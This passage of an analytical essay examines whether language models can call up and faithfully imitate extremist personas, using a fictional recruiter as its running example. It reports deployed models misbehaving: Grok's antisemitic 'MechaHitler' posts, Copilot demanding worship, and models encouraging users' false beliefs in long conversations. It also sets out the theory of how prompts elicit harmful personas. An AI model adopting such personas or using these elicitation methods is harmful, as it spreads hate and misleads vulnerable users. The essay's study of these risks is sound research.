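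The number of possible characters grows very quickly with the number of traits. Ten traits with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations, more than twice the number of documents in Dolma. A model's range is therefore much wider than the record, which weakens an objection to the strong claim from the previous section. The model may be able to emulate a character missing from the record by combining traits it has learned. It may even produce a character more skilled than anyone in the data. Janus cites the Decision Transformer, which learned from random sequences of actions and could still produce very good ones.

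But the model has no way to check a new combination. Training corrects each prediction against the next word in a document, so it can't correct predictions about a character who appears in none. Suppose the data contains many bold recruiters and many shy people, but no shy recruiters. One model might write a man who stammers through Pell's usual speech, while another might write one who avoids speeches and wins people over by listening. Both models would fit the training data equally well, and only somebody who had met a shy recruiter could tell which character was more accurate. Janus makes the general point that many different rules can predict a limited sample equally well and then disagree about everything outside it.

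*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) found that models were on average 9.7 per cent less steerable towards personas whose traits rarely go together than towards ordinary ones. The gap was largest for political personas. The suggested explanation is that models overgeneralise from a demographic description and portray a typical member of the group instead of the individual described. The models tested are now old, but researchers still consider this an open problem.

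*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who supports strong limits on emissions. Most people like her would vote to phase out coal, but she might vote against it because she cares more about a stable electricity grid. A model that follows the majority would then predict her vote incorrectly. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) records that some models refused to write a persona on the grounds that its traits contradicted each other.

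Armed groups contain many people whose traits seem to conflict, such as a member of the Front who has begun to doubt its cause but still collects money for it every Friday, or a commander who despises his own side's propaganda. Training data is thinnest for these people, so a model has to rely most on recombination in the cases where it is least reliable.

### The actress argument

A network that can write a villain's words need not be villainous itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares illustrate this on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book, by comparing the network to an actress. She has to learn to predict what every drunk in a certain bar will say, which requires knowing each of them as an individual and not just having a general impression of drunkenness. Similarly, training rewards a language model for predicting particular authors in particular contexts, never for imitating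 an average person.

Yudkowsky and Soares then claim that predicting a state takes different machinery from being in it. The actress may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but she stays sober, even if someone asks her to predict what one of the drunks would do and then do it herself.

Being drunk would make her worse at the task, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, that process would remove any change that impaired her thinking. By the same reasoning, disordered processing wouldn't help a model learn to predict accounts of drug trips.

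This step connects the story with how training works, and it is most convincing for states like drunkenness, which impair thinking in general. Hatred of an enemy does not obviously impair prediction that way, but the argument can be adapted to it. A network that always hated the Front's enemies would be bad at predicting what those enemies write, and what most other authors in the corpus write. Training on prediction therefore discourages a permanent commitment to any one character, but not a commitment that lasts only as long as the document.

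Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a language model need not become angry to predict anger. People often predict anger by becoming slightly angry themselves, which works because they have similar brains and can each use their own as a template for somebody else's. A language model starts out with nothing like a human mind and has to learn to predict many different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares add that good reasoning under uncertainty usually keeps several possibilities open, which is different from acting out one of them. They therefore regard the model's humanlike behaviour as a mask.

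The argument covers training on prediction alone. Post-training repeatedly rewards the same character, so the network has less need to keep many characters apart. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that developers may force humanlike behaviour on purpose, but they hold that it takes a further argument to show that the network then comes to resemble its character. The experiments on harmful features do not supply one, because if an actress had a part of her brain for playing drunks, stimulating it would also make her act drunk without being drunk.

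The main reply is that behaviour can matter whatever lies behind it. Janus asks, "aren't actions what ultimately matter?", and cites an argument that a model's actions can be as deadly as those of an agent that cares about consequences, even if the model does not. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model which predicts Alice's angry behaviour well enough can probably imitate it. Janus also doubts that there is anyone behind the characters a model plays. During pre-training the network only predicts existing text and is never exposed to the results of text it produces, so nothing in that training would lead it to develop preferences about those results.

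The actress argument therefore does not affect describing or voicing. It has some bearing on acting out, because an actress can depart from the script. If something behind the character had aims of its own, an agent that had played Pell faithfully for weeks might suddenly do something that nobody could have predicted from knowing Pell. For behaviour that nobody requested, the argument implies that learning to predict militants should not by itself turn a model into one. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would still only be performing kindness.

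## Which learned characters a context can call up

A model that has learned many characters writes as only a few of them at any moment, and its context largely determines which. The context includes the user's messages, the developer's instructions and everything the model has written so far. The third premise of the strong claim is that some context can call up the behaviour in question. Researchers have argued mathematically that such a context always exists for a wide class of behaviours.

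### A model as a mixture of characters

Let *c* be the context, *x* a possible continuation and *z* a persona. The model's probability for the continuation is then a sum over personas:

$$P(x \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(x \mid z, c)$$

Each persona contributes its probability of continuing with *x*, weighted by how probable that persona is given the context. This formula has the same form as Kang and colleagues' formula for human writers, but it describes the model's output.

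By Bayes' rule, a persona's weight depends on its prior weight, which it has before any text appears, and on how likely it was to produce the context. For Pell, the Ostrel Front's recruiter, the rule gives:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{Pell}\mid c)}{P(\text{others}\mid c)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Pell})}{P(\text{others})} + \log\frac{P(c\mid \text{Pell})}{P(c\mid \text{others})}$$

The last term is the evidence for Pell, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

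Suppose that Pell's prior weight is one in a million and that each sentence in his style adds 0.5 nats of evidence for him. The odds against him start at 13.8 nats, so he reaches even odds after about 28 sentences. His weight rises quickly around that point, from about 2 per cent after 20 sentences to 55 per cent after 28 and more than 98 per cent after 36. If his prior weight were one in a trillion, he would reach even odds after about 55 sentences, so making him a million times rarer only doubles the length required. If his prior weight were zero, no context could call him up, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

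On these assumptions, a character's rarity in the training data does little to stop a context from calling it up. By the earlier estimate, about one document in 2,800 in Dolma is extremist. If a base model gave extremist writers that prior weight, and each sentence again added 0.5 nats in their favour, they would reach even odds after 16 sentences. A share of documents is only a rough guide to a persona's prior weight, but the number of sentences needed is not very sensitive to that weight.

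### Behavior Expectation Bounds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, developed this reasoning into a theorem. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, starts with a function *B* that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behaviour, such as politeness. The model's behaviour after a prompt *s*\* is the expected score of the next sentence:

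$$B_{\mathbb{P}}(s^*) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathbb{P}(\cdot \mid s^*)}[B(s)]$$

They then divide the model's distribution over texts into an ill-behaved component and a well-behaved one, where α is the prior weight of the ill-behaved component:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\, \mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{P}_+$$

The theorem has three conditions. The weight α must be greater than zero. The ill-behaved component must have an expected score of at most γ, a negative number, whatever the prompt. And the two components must stay distinguishable: however many sentences the ill-behaved component has already written, its next sentence must add, on average, more than β nats of evidence that this component is the one writing. In the example of Pell, β is roughly 0.5.

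Under these conditions, for any ε above zero, there is a prompt that brings the whole model's expected score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

With α at one in a million, β at 0.5 and ε at 0.1, the bound is about 35 sentences. This is more than the 28 in the earlier example because it takes more evidence for the ill-behaved component to dominate the output almost completely than to reach even odds.

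Wolf and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem for common defences. If the developer puts well-behaved text at the start of the context, the bound grows roughly in proportion to the length of that text. If the developer samples several answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of samples, so choosing among 100 answers adds only about nine sentences to the bound when β is 0.5. In a conversation, the bound also grows with the amount the model writes, because each refusal is evidence that the speaker is the Assistant.

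In their abstract, they describe the result as covering any behaviour that the model has a finite probability of showing, which is broader than what they prove. A model could write each sentence independently of everything before it and produce a vicious one once in a million times. No prompt could make viciousness more likely in this model, because prompts don't affect its output. The theorem does not apply to it, since no part of its distribution would keep behaving badly over many sentences. The theorem requires the small probability to belong to a persistent character that the context can single out.

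### Whether a model divides into characters

In theory, one can always write a model's distribution as a mixture, for example by grouping its training documents by source. Whether real models contain components that meet the theorem's conditions is an empirical question.

Wolf and colleagues could not extract such components, so as a stand-in they compared Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model, with a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable. For agreeableness and hostility to immigration in Llama-family models, they estimate that log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. The prior weights would then be between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion, but each sentence would supply so much evidence that the odds would be even after one to six sentences. For agreeableness in the Llama chat model, their fitted value was three sentences, and the model's behaviour did change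 at about that length.

This supports the theorem reasonably well, though a separately fine-tuned model may differ from whatever the original contains. The two behaviours are also easy to recognise from a single sentence. A recruiter like Pell, who starts with friendly questions and hides what he wants, would reveal much less per sentence, so β would be smaller and the context would have to be longer.

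Measurements of a network's internal state also give some support to the idea of a mixture. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) tracks the state of a post-trained model as it reads an increasing number of first-person statements by one of three personas. The state was expressed as a mix of the three personas, with coefficients that add up to 1. By the end, the matching persona's coefficient averaged 0.96. However, the calculation included only those three personas, so the coefficient does not show whether the model was also drawing on others.

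The main evidence against the mixture comes from a test of whether models update as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a model to invent the other 50. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they should not change the model's predictions. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on simple artificial data with models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The predictions stayed stable on average over short runs of the models' own output but drifted over longer ones. Falck et al. conclude that the models do not learn from context in a Bayesian way. The models are old and the data were much simpler than a conversation, but the result suggests that the mixture formula is least reliable after a model has read a lot of its own output,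 as it does in a long role-play.

Long conversations have a similar effect on the Assistant. As Understanding AI recounts, researchers in the Anthropic Fellows program found a pattern in the internal states of three open models, called the Assistant Axis, that tracks how strongly a model is playing the Assistant. When simulated users talked about AI consciousness or their own depression, the models' values on this axis fell and the models began to encourage the users' false beliefs, though none of the users had asked for a different character. When the researchers raised the values artificially, the models went back to behaving like the Assistant. One uncritical reply in the context makes another more likely, and the effect can build up.

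### How much context it takes

Fifty-five sentences come to perhaps 1,400 tokens, and many current models accept hundreds of thousands. If evidence for a character keeps accumulating at a steady rate, the length of the prompt needed is unlikely to protect a model. A much shorter prompt may be enough. In February 2024, a single short message could make Microsoft's Copilot answer as a tyrant who demanded worship, before Microsoft blocked the message within days.

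But each additional sentence may add less evidence than the last. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the evidence for a persona as a power law in the number of examples, instead of a fixed amount for each one. If the total evidence after *n* sentences were 0.5 times the square root of *n*, a persona with a prior weight of one in a million would need about 760 sentences to reach even odds, instead of 28, and one with a prior weight of one in a trillion would need about 3,050. Wolf and colleagues show that their theorem can still hold when the decline follows a power law, but it then requires longer prompts.

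A steeper decline in the evidence each sentence adds would prevent the context from making an initially unlikely persona probable. If the first sentence added 0.5 nats and each later sentence added 10 per cent less than the one before, the total could never exceed 5 nats. A persona that began with a probability of one in a million would never rise above about one in 6,700, however long the context became.

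Additional evidence could stop helping in this way when two characters write alike. Fifty sentences in Pell's voice are evidence for a real recruiter, but they are almost equally good evidence for a novelist writing a recruiter's dialogue or a court transcript reproducing his messages. More sentences of the same kind won't distinguish these possibilities. Since writing about extremists is more common than writing by them, the novelist or the court reporter may well be more probable from the start. The reader would see Pell's voice in each case, but the novelist's story might soon turn against him.

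### Small weight or none

Under the theorem, a character is unreachable only if its prior weight is zero, not just tiny. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so it never gives any text a probability of exactly zero. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) states that a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. But even a model with no knowledge of recruiters would give Pell's speech some minute probability, as random typing would. A context can call up a recruiter only if the model has learned a persistent character who would go on speaking that way.

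Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, investigated whether post-training removes unwanted behaviours or only reduces their prior weight. They fitted a formula derived from Bayes' rule to how a model's output changes as its context includes more examples. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that post-training had lowered the fitted prior weight of harmful behaviours, but the behaviours still returned with enough examples in the context.

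The fitted weights are less certain than the return of the behaviour, which does not depend on the formula. Across seven post-trained models, the Bayesian formula and three rivals fitted about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula better predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5 per cent, but only in small models trained on artificial data. Arora and colleagues therefore describe their results as compatible with a Bayesian account and do not claim to have proved it.

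Ordinary testing cannot easily tell a tiny weight from none. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the number of samples needed to find every kind of output that occurs with at least a given probability. A tester who sorts outputs into extremist and not extremist, and wants 95 per cent confidence, needs 368 samples to find a kind that occurs at least 1 per cent of the time, and about 3.7 million to find one that occurs once in a million times. The guarantee holds only for the range of inputs the tester chose to sample from, so it gives no assurance about a user who deliberately looks for an unusual context.

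### What a context can reliably reach

Other formal work sets a stricter standard than non-zero probability. *Taming AI Bots* calls a model controllable if every meaningful sentence has some starting context that leads to it almost certainly within a finite number of steps. The set of reachable meanings shrinks under a realistic time limit, such as one working day. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) defines the set of outputs a user can reach from a given starting text with a prompt of limited length. It also proves upper bounds on what that set can contain for self-attention, the mechanism that relates the words in a context to each other.

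Cheng and colleagues distinguish between outputs a model can reach from one particular starting point and outputs it can reach from all of them. They tested three small models on a harmless task, writing a story at a requested level of formality, over five turns in which the user told the model how far off it was. Without examples, none of the models could cover the whole range of formality. After five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Larger Qwen models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.33 for random answers.

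These results are consistent with Wolf and colleagues' theorem, which allows any prompt, while Cheng and colleagues used ordinary requests and feedback. The theorem also requires only that the average score become bad enough, which many different characters could achieve. Bringing out a recruiter with a particular mixture of warmth and menace is more like hitting a requested level of formality. A user may therefore find it easier to get something vicious from a model than to get Pell.

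### From the next sentence to a course of action

Wolf and colleagues' main theorem concerns the next sentence. They acknowledge that judging a longer output would require scoring it as a whole, and suggest using larger units such as paragraphs. That might extend the result to a long speech by Pell, but not to acting as he does for several weeks.

A context may affect a model's stated beliefs and its actions differently. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) therefore measures them separately, by asking the model what it believes and by recording the actions it chooses when it has tools. For example, a model could defend an extremist group's cause in conversation but still decline to send a recruiting message when it has access to an email account.

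As an agent works, its context also fills with search results, error messages and replies from strangers, most of which look more like an ordinary assistant's work than like Pell's writing. Suppose that the odds favour Pell by 40 to 1 and that each such item adds 0.1 nats of evidence for the Assistant. After 37 items the odds would be about even, unless Pell's own actions, which also enter the context, had added as much evidence for Pell. The mixture formula is consistent with either outcome, so the argument for voicing does not establish that a context can make a model act out a militant's plans.

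### Grok in July 2025

The Grok episode shows that a context can call up an extremist voice in a deployed product. On Friday 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), a weekend update added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places in the context. The new line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated.

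In its antisemitic posts of Tuesday 8 July, Grok treated a Jewish surname as a sign of hostility to white people. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jews, it named Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust, and other users got it to write violent stories about rape. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting. xAI removed the line that day and stopped Grok's text replies.

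In an apology published late that Friday, xAI gave a somewhat different explanation. It traced the behaviour to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. After experimenting with the instructions, xAI blamed the line about offending people who are politically correct and two others. One was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post Grok was answering, and the other was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to continue whatever leanings a thread already showed, including hate speech.

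The line NPR reported is not among those xAI blamed, and xAI had an interest in presenting the problem as a technical mistake. But in both accounts, the cause was Grok's instructions. If that is right, the network could already write in a Nazi voice, and a few lines about tone, combined with hostile posts, were enough to make it do so.

The mixture formula explains part of this. An instruction to match the tone of a thread makes every hateful post in it stronger evidence for a hateful speaker, and Grok's own replies then added to that evidence. But Grok was also inconsistent. Understanding AI quotes the YouTuber Aric Floyd, who observed that early in the day Grok praised Hitler when baited, then called him a genocidal monster when asked to follow up. If the earlier posts had firmly established a Nazi persona, Grok should have continued in the same voice. At that stage, it seems more to have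 been echoing whoever had just addressed it than playing one stable extremist character.

The name "MechaHitler" still caused problems after the update. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, reports that xAI soon had to adjust the prompts of its newer model, Grok 4. The model had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler".

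## How faithful the imitation is

Even if a context gets an AI to write in Pell's voice, the imitation may be inaccurate. Testing fidelity, the fourth premise of the strong claim, requires a record of what the imitated people said or did. Armed groups leave few such records. Fidelity is much easier to measure in laboratory games, where psychologists have recorded millions of choices made by ordinary people.

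### Predicting choices in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe Centaur, a model they built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. They rewrote the results of 160 experiments as text, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and sees how many points each choice wins. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on these texts, training it to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions around them.

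They kept back a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t(\text{the participant's choice at step } t)$$

A lower score means that the model gave higher probabilities to what people chose. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the fine-tuning scored 0.58, and psychologists' own models, each designed for one kind of task, averaged 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent on (geometric) average, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments where a comparison was possible. Llama did almost as well as the psychologists' models without being trained on these experiments, which supports the view that predicting text teaches a model something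 about how people decide.

Centaur also did well on some tasks outside its training data. In one experiment in the data, participants imagined flying spaceships to distant planets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices when the story was about magic carpets. It also predicted people's responses better than Llama did in a game with three options and on a set of logic problems, although its training data contained no games with exactly three options and no experiments on logical reasoning.

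These results are strong, but they cover a narrow kind of behaviour. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were mostly from Western, educated and rich societies, and that the data lack information about individuals, such as age and personality. The participants were playing for points, and none had to make a choice as serious as whether to inform on a friend.

### What the predictions rest on

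Centaur may be predicting people's behaviour without using much information about the task they are doing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from the four tasks on which it did best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, and on two of them it did so even when the text contained only the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, likewise conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises the possibility that hidden regularities in the training data help Centaur succeed.

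In another test, Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time. Centaur's predictions did not follow the order, and they count this as a failure to understand. But the text also contained a long series of choices by someone who was not pressing J every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the order. The tests without instructions are more informative, but even in those, Centaur did significantly worse than with the full text, so it was making some use of the instructions.

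Changes in wording caused a more serious problem. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short descriptions of moral or immoral acts and changed a few words in each so that it looked similar but meant something different. They had 374 people and four models, including Centaur, rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between Centaur's ratings and people's was almost perfect for the original descriptions, at 0.99, but fell to 0.61 for the altered ones.

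People rated cutting off an elder's beard to shame him at −2.94 and cutting it off to shave him at +0.48, while OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rated them at −3.90 and −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners and disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners, but GPT-4o mini approved of both almost equally. On average, such changes in wording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o mini's by 0.42. They moved Llama's by 1.18 and Centaur's by 1.25, so Centaur's training on ten million human choices had hardly helped.

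Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise to text with similar wording, not to text with similar meaning. That seems too strong, given Centaur's success with the magic carpets. The effect may also be smaller in current models, since all four tested date from 2024 or earlier. But the experiment does show that a model can match human responses almost perfectly on familiar material and still make large errors on unfamiliar material. A militant's moral judgements often depend on a detail of this kind, such as whether the victim was a soldier or a soldier's brother.

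A model can also differ from people by having too few limitations. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues object that Centaur lacks the basic constraints of the human mind and therefore behaves implausibly when experiments are changed in simple ways. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that their tests found its short-term memory and reaction times to be considerably different from people's. A faithful imitation of Pell would sometimes forget his promises and would make worse decisions when tired.

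### Acting without a human to follow

In most of these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and then saw what the person had chosen. An agent acting as Pell gets no such correction. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model can do well at the first task and still fail at the second. Suppose Pell sends a recruit a friendly message every day for 29 days and on the thirtieth day asks him to carry a package. A model that always predicts another friendly message is right 97 per cent of the time. Run by itself, it would send only friendly messages and never recruit anybody.

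In one test, Centaur played a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the two swap after 50 rounds. People usually notice and change machines within several rounds. When Centaur played on its own, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the originally better machine to the end. The ordinary Llama model was worse at predicting the next choice but better at switching. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears.

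Namazova and colleagues also used human data from the horizon task, in which players have either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have more choices left, because they have time to use what they learn. Centaur did not reproduce this difference when it played on its own. Binz and colleagues had reported that on the same task Centaur earned about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Different patterns of choices can earn the same average score, but the two findings about exploration are hard to reconcile. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, including continuing to use a rule after it had changed.

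For emulating militants, the difference between predicting and acting matters more than Centaur's exact score. Many of a recruiter's most important decisions are changes of plan, such as dropping a recruit who asks too many questions. These decisions are rare, so a model can miss most of them and still predict his behaviour well on an average day.

### Playing villains

Fiction contains a great deal of malice, which laboratory games lack. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses fiction to test whether chat models can play bad characters as well as good ones. Its benchmark, Moral RolePlay, draws on an existing collection of fictional scenes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the characters into four moral levels and labelled their traits. The researchers then picked 800 characters from 325 scenes, with 200 characters at each level. Each model received a character's profile,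 a scene and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

Other language models acted as judges. They listed every point at which the performance contradicted the character's traits and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. The score was then:

$$S = 5 - 0.5\,D - 0.1\,D_m + 0.15\,T$$

Here *D* is the sum of the severities, *D*ₘ is the highest single severity, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. A character who speaks four times and makes one mistake of severity 3 would get 5 − 1.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.8. The last term compensates for the greater chance of mistakes in a longer performance.

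| Moral level | Share of the full collection | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 23.6% | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 46.3% | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 27.5% | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.6% | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between well-meaning characters and selfish ones. The further drop from selfish to malicious characters was only 0.09. The pattern was the same whether the prompt addressed the model as the character or as an actor playing it, and letting models reason before answering did not help.

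In one scene, Maeve, a cunning fairy queen, tries to get into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious and calculating king. GLM-4.6, which scored best on villains, wrote a tense conversation in which each probed the other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match in which she insulted him openly and he threatened her physically. The judges deducted 8 points from the first version and 16 from the second. Yi and colleagues found that models replaced subtle manipulation with crude aggression in many performances. This would ruin an imitation of Pell, because he never raises his voice and his recruits would leave if he did.

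The decline is consistent but not very large. The difference between paragons and villains is 0.59, equivalent to a little more than one extra point of severity per performance. Because longer performances earn a bonus, villains would also score this much lower if they made the same mistakes but spoke about four fewer times. We can't tell from the published scores how much each contributes.

### Whether safety training is the cause

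Yi and colleagues attribute models' difficulty playing villains to the training that makes them honest and helpful. In their tests, models lost more points for portraying negative traits such as deceitfulness than for positive ones. They note that Anthropic's Claude models, which they describe as strongly aligned, ranked between tenth and sixteenth of 18 at playing villains, despite ranking near the top for general conversation.

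The scores for individual traits fit this explanation badly. At every moral level where both traits occur, models lost more points on loyal characters than on manipulative ones. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.74 for the loyal and 3.39 for the manipulative. There is no obvious reason why safety training would make a model avoid portraying loyalty. The same trait also tended to have a higher penalty in a worse character. Ambition, for example, had a penalty of 3.03 in flawed but good characters and 3.51 in villains. This suggests that models struggle partly with combining traits, such as devotion to comrades and cruelty to everybody else. There were only 23 loyal villains, but members of armed groups often fit that description.

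The ranking of models is inconclusive too. From paragons to villains, scores for Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell by 0.64 to 0.81 points, depending on the version. Scores for xAI's Grok 4 Fast fell by 0.72 without reasoning and 0.75 with it. Grok 4 scored 2.54 for villains, the same as the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, despite the "MechaHitler" episode a few months earlier. A willingness to write offensive text is evidently not enough to make a model good at playing villains.

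Another possible explanation is that models were trained on few examples of villains. Villains make up only 2.6 per cent of the characters in the collection, and if they are similarly rare in fiction generally, that might explain the small final drop. It can't explain the large drop, because egoists are more common in the collection than paragons and still score 0.50 lower.

The judges may also account for part of the decline. They are language models, and Yi and colleagues do not report having human readers check their scores. A judge given a description of Pell as "manipulative" and "cruel" might mark his kindness to a recruit as a mistake when he is using it to manipulate the recruit. A judge has more chances to make this error with villains who hide their intentions than with heroes who say what they mean.

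The most direct test of safety training's effect would have a model play the same characters before and after that training. Moral RolePlay included only chat models that had already been through post-training, so it cannot show what that training changed. There is reasonably good evidence that chat models play selfish and malicious characters less well, but it remains unproven that safety training is the main cause.

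### More detail, less difference

A user who is unhappy with a crude Pell will probably add details such as his age, schooling, how he makes decisions and what happened to his family. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* that adding attributes can make simulated people more alike, an effect they call persona manifold collapse. They began with personas defined only by age and gender, then added education, decision style and background, one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about matters such as advertising and lifestyle. The researchers averaged the model's final-layer activations over each persona's answers and measured the distance between every pair of personas.

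| Model | Age and gender only | All five attributes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | 23% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | 54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | 35% |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | 29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | 55% |

The post-trained models kept simple personas much further apart than the base models did, but with full descriptions, both kinds of model kept them about equally far apart. So post-training seems to have exaggerated the differences between simple types, such as a young woman and an old man, and richer descriptions removed the exaggeration. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that post-training makes the collapse worse, which is true in percentage terms, but these figures give no reason to think that a base model would keep two fully described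 recruiters further apart than a post-trained model would.

The personas' faithfulness depended more on which attributes the researchers combined than on how long the descriptions were. The distances did not shrink steadily as descriptions of the same attributes grew from 15 to 2,050 tokens. In another test, adding 1,200 to 1,500 tokens of narrative about the same attributes barely changed how well personas matched human moral judgements. Political identity, which any description of a militant has to include, often made personas less faithful when combined with other traits, as did income, although one model handled the combination of gender and politics well.

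Activations are only an indirect measure, so the researchers also looked at answers. They took pairs of social groups that disagree strongly in real surveys and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most also differed most in the models' imitations. The correlations were weak or negative, from 0.30 for the base version of Qwen3 8B on political questions to −0.37 for GPT-4o on how much people like certain websites. They might have been higher if the test had also included groups that largely agree, because correlations tend to be weaker when a sample leaves out most of the range.

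Simple personas also did better when a model had to predict whether a marketing email would get many clicks. The model was right 70 per cent of the time with personas that gave only an age and a gender, and 59 per cent with detailed customer profiles. But the detailed profiles described a company's ideal customers, so the two sets differed in whom they described as well as in how much detail they gave.

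All of these experiments used descriptions of people. A user could instead supply fifty of Pell's own messages, which would show how his traits work together rather than just list them. Persona manifold collapse is therefore a reason to doubt long character sheets, but not evidence that all added context makes an imitation worse.

### Groups as outsiders see them

A model can also make every member of a group sound much the same. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They say a model misportrays a group if its answers are closer to what outsiders imagine members would say than to what members do say, and flattens a group if its answers vary less than the members' own.

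They trace the first fault to the training data. Writers rarely state their identity, so much of the text that names a group comes from people outside it. This probably applies to extremists too, since much more of the training data is about them than by them. A model asked to imitate "a member of the Ostrel Front" might therefore portray the Front as journalists and prosecutors describe it. A sample of a member's writing, which may never name the Front, could work better.

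Schröder and colleagues review other evidence of flattening. In one study they cite, a researcher compared interviews with real podcast creators with interviews that ChatGPT had invented. The invented creators were believable as individuals but had noticeably few clear-cut opinions. In the Front's case, flattening would remove the most important internal differences, such as those between the fundraiser who wants a ceasefire and the young fighter who thinks the commander has gone soft.

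### Early tests of extremist text

Researchers who first tested imitation of real extremist movements mainly assessed whether the text was believable. In 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Given a few examples in its context, it consistently answered questions as a believer in the QAnon conspiracy theory would, and it could continue an extremist forum thread in a suitable style. They considered GPT-3 a large advance on its predecessor, GPT-2. The CREST experiment, published in 2022, was less successful with longer texts.

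Both are now out of date as measurements of what models can write, but they still help to distinguish credibility from fidelity. Text is credible if readers accept it as the work of an extremist, which is easy to achieve with propaganda because it repeats a few themes and slogans. Fidelity depends on how closely the text matches what a particular person or group would have written in the same situation. An invented speech by the Front's commander could fool a specialist and still announce a policy the commander would never have adopted.

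Moral RolePlay is closer to a test of fidelity, because it checks each performance against a description of the character. But its villains come from fiction. It defines them by an intention to harm others or cause chaos, a definition that fits most militants no better than the evil persona vector does. A model could therefore score higher by getting better at writing fictional villains, without getting better at imitating a real recruiter.

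### How models judge armed groups

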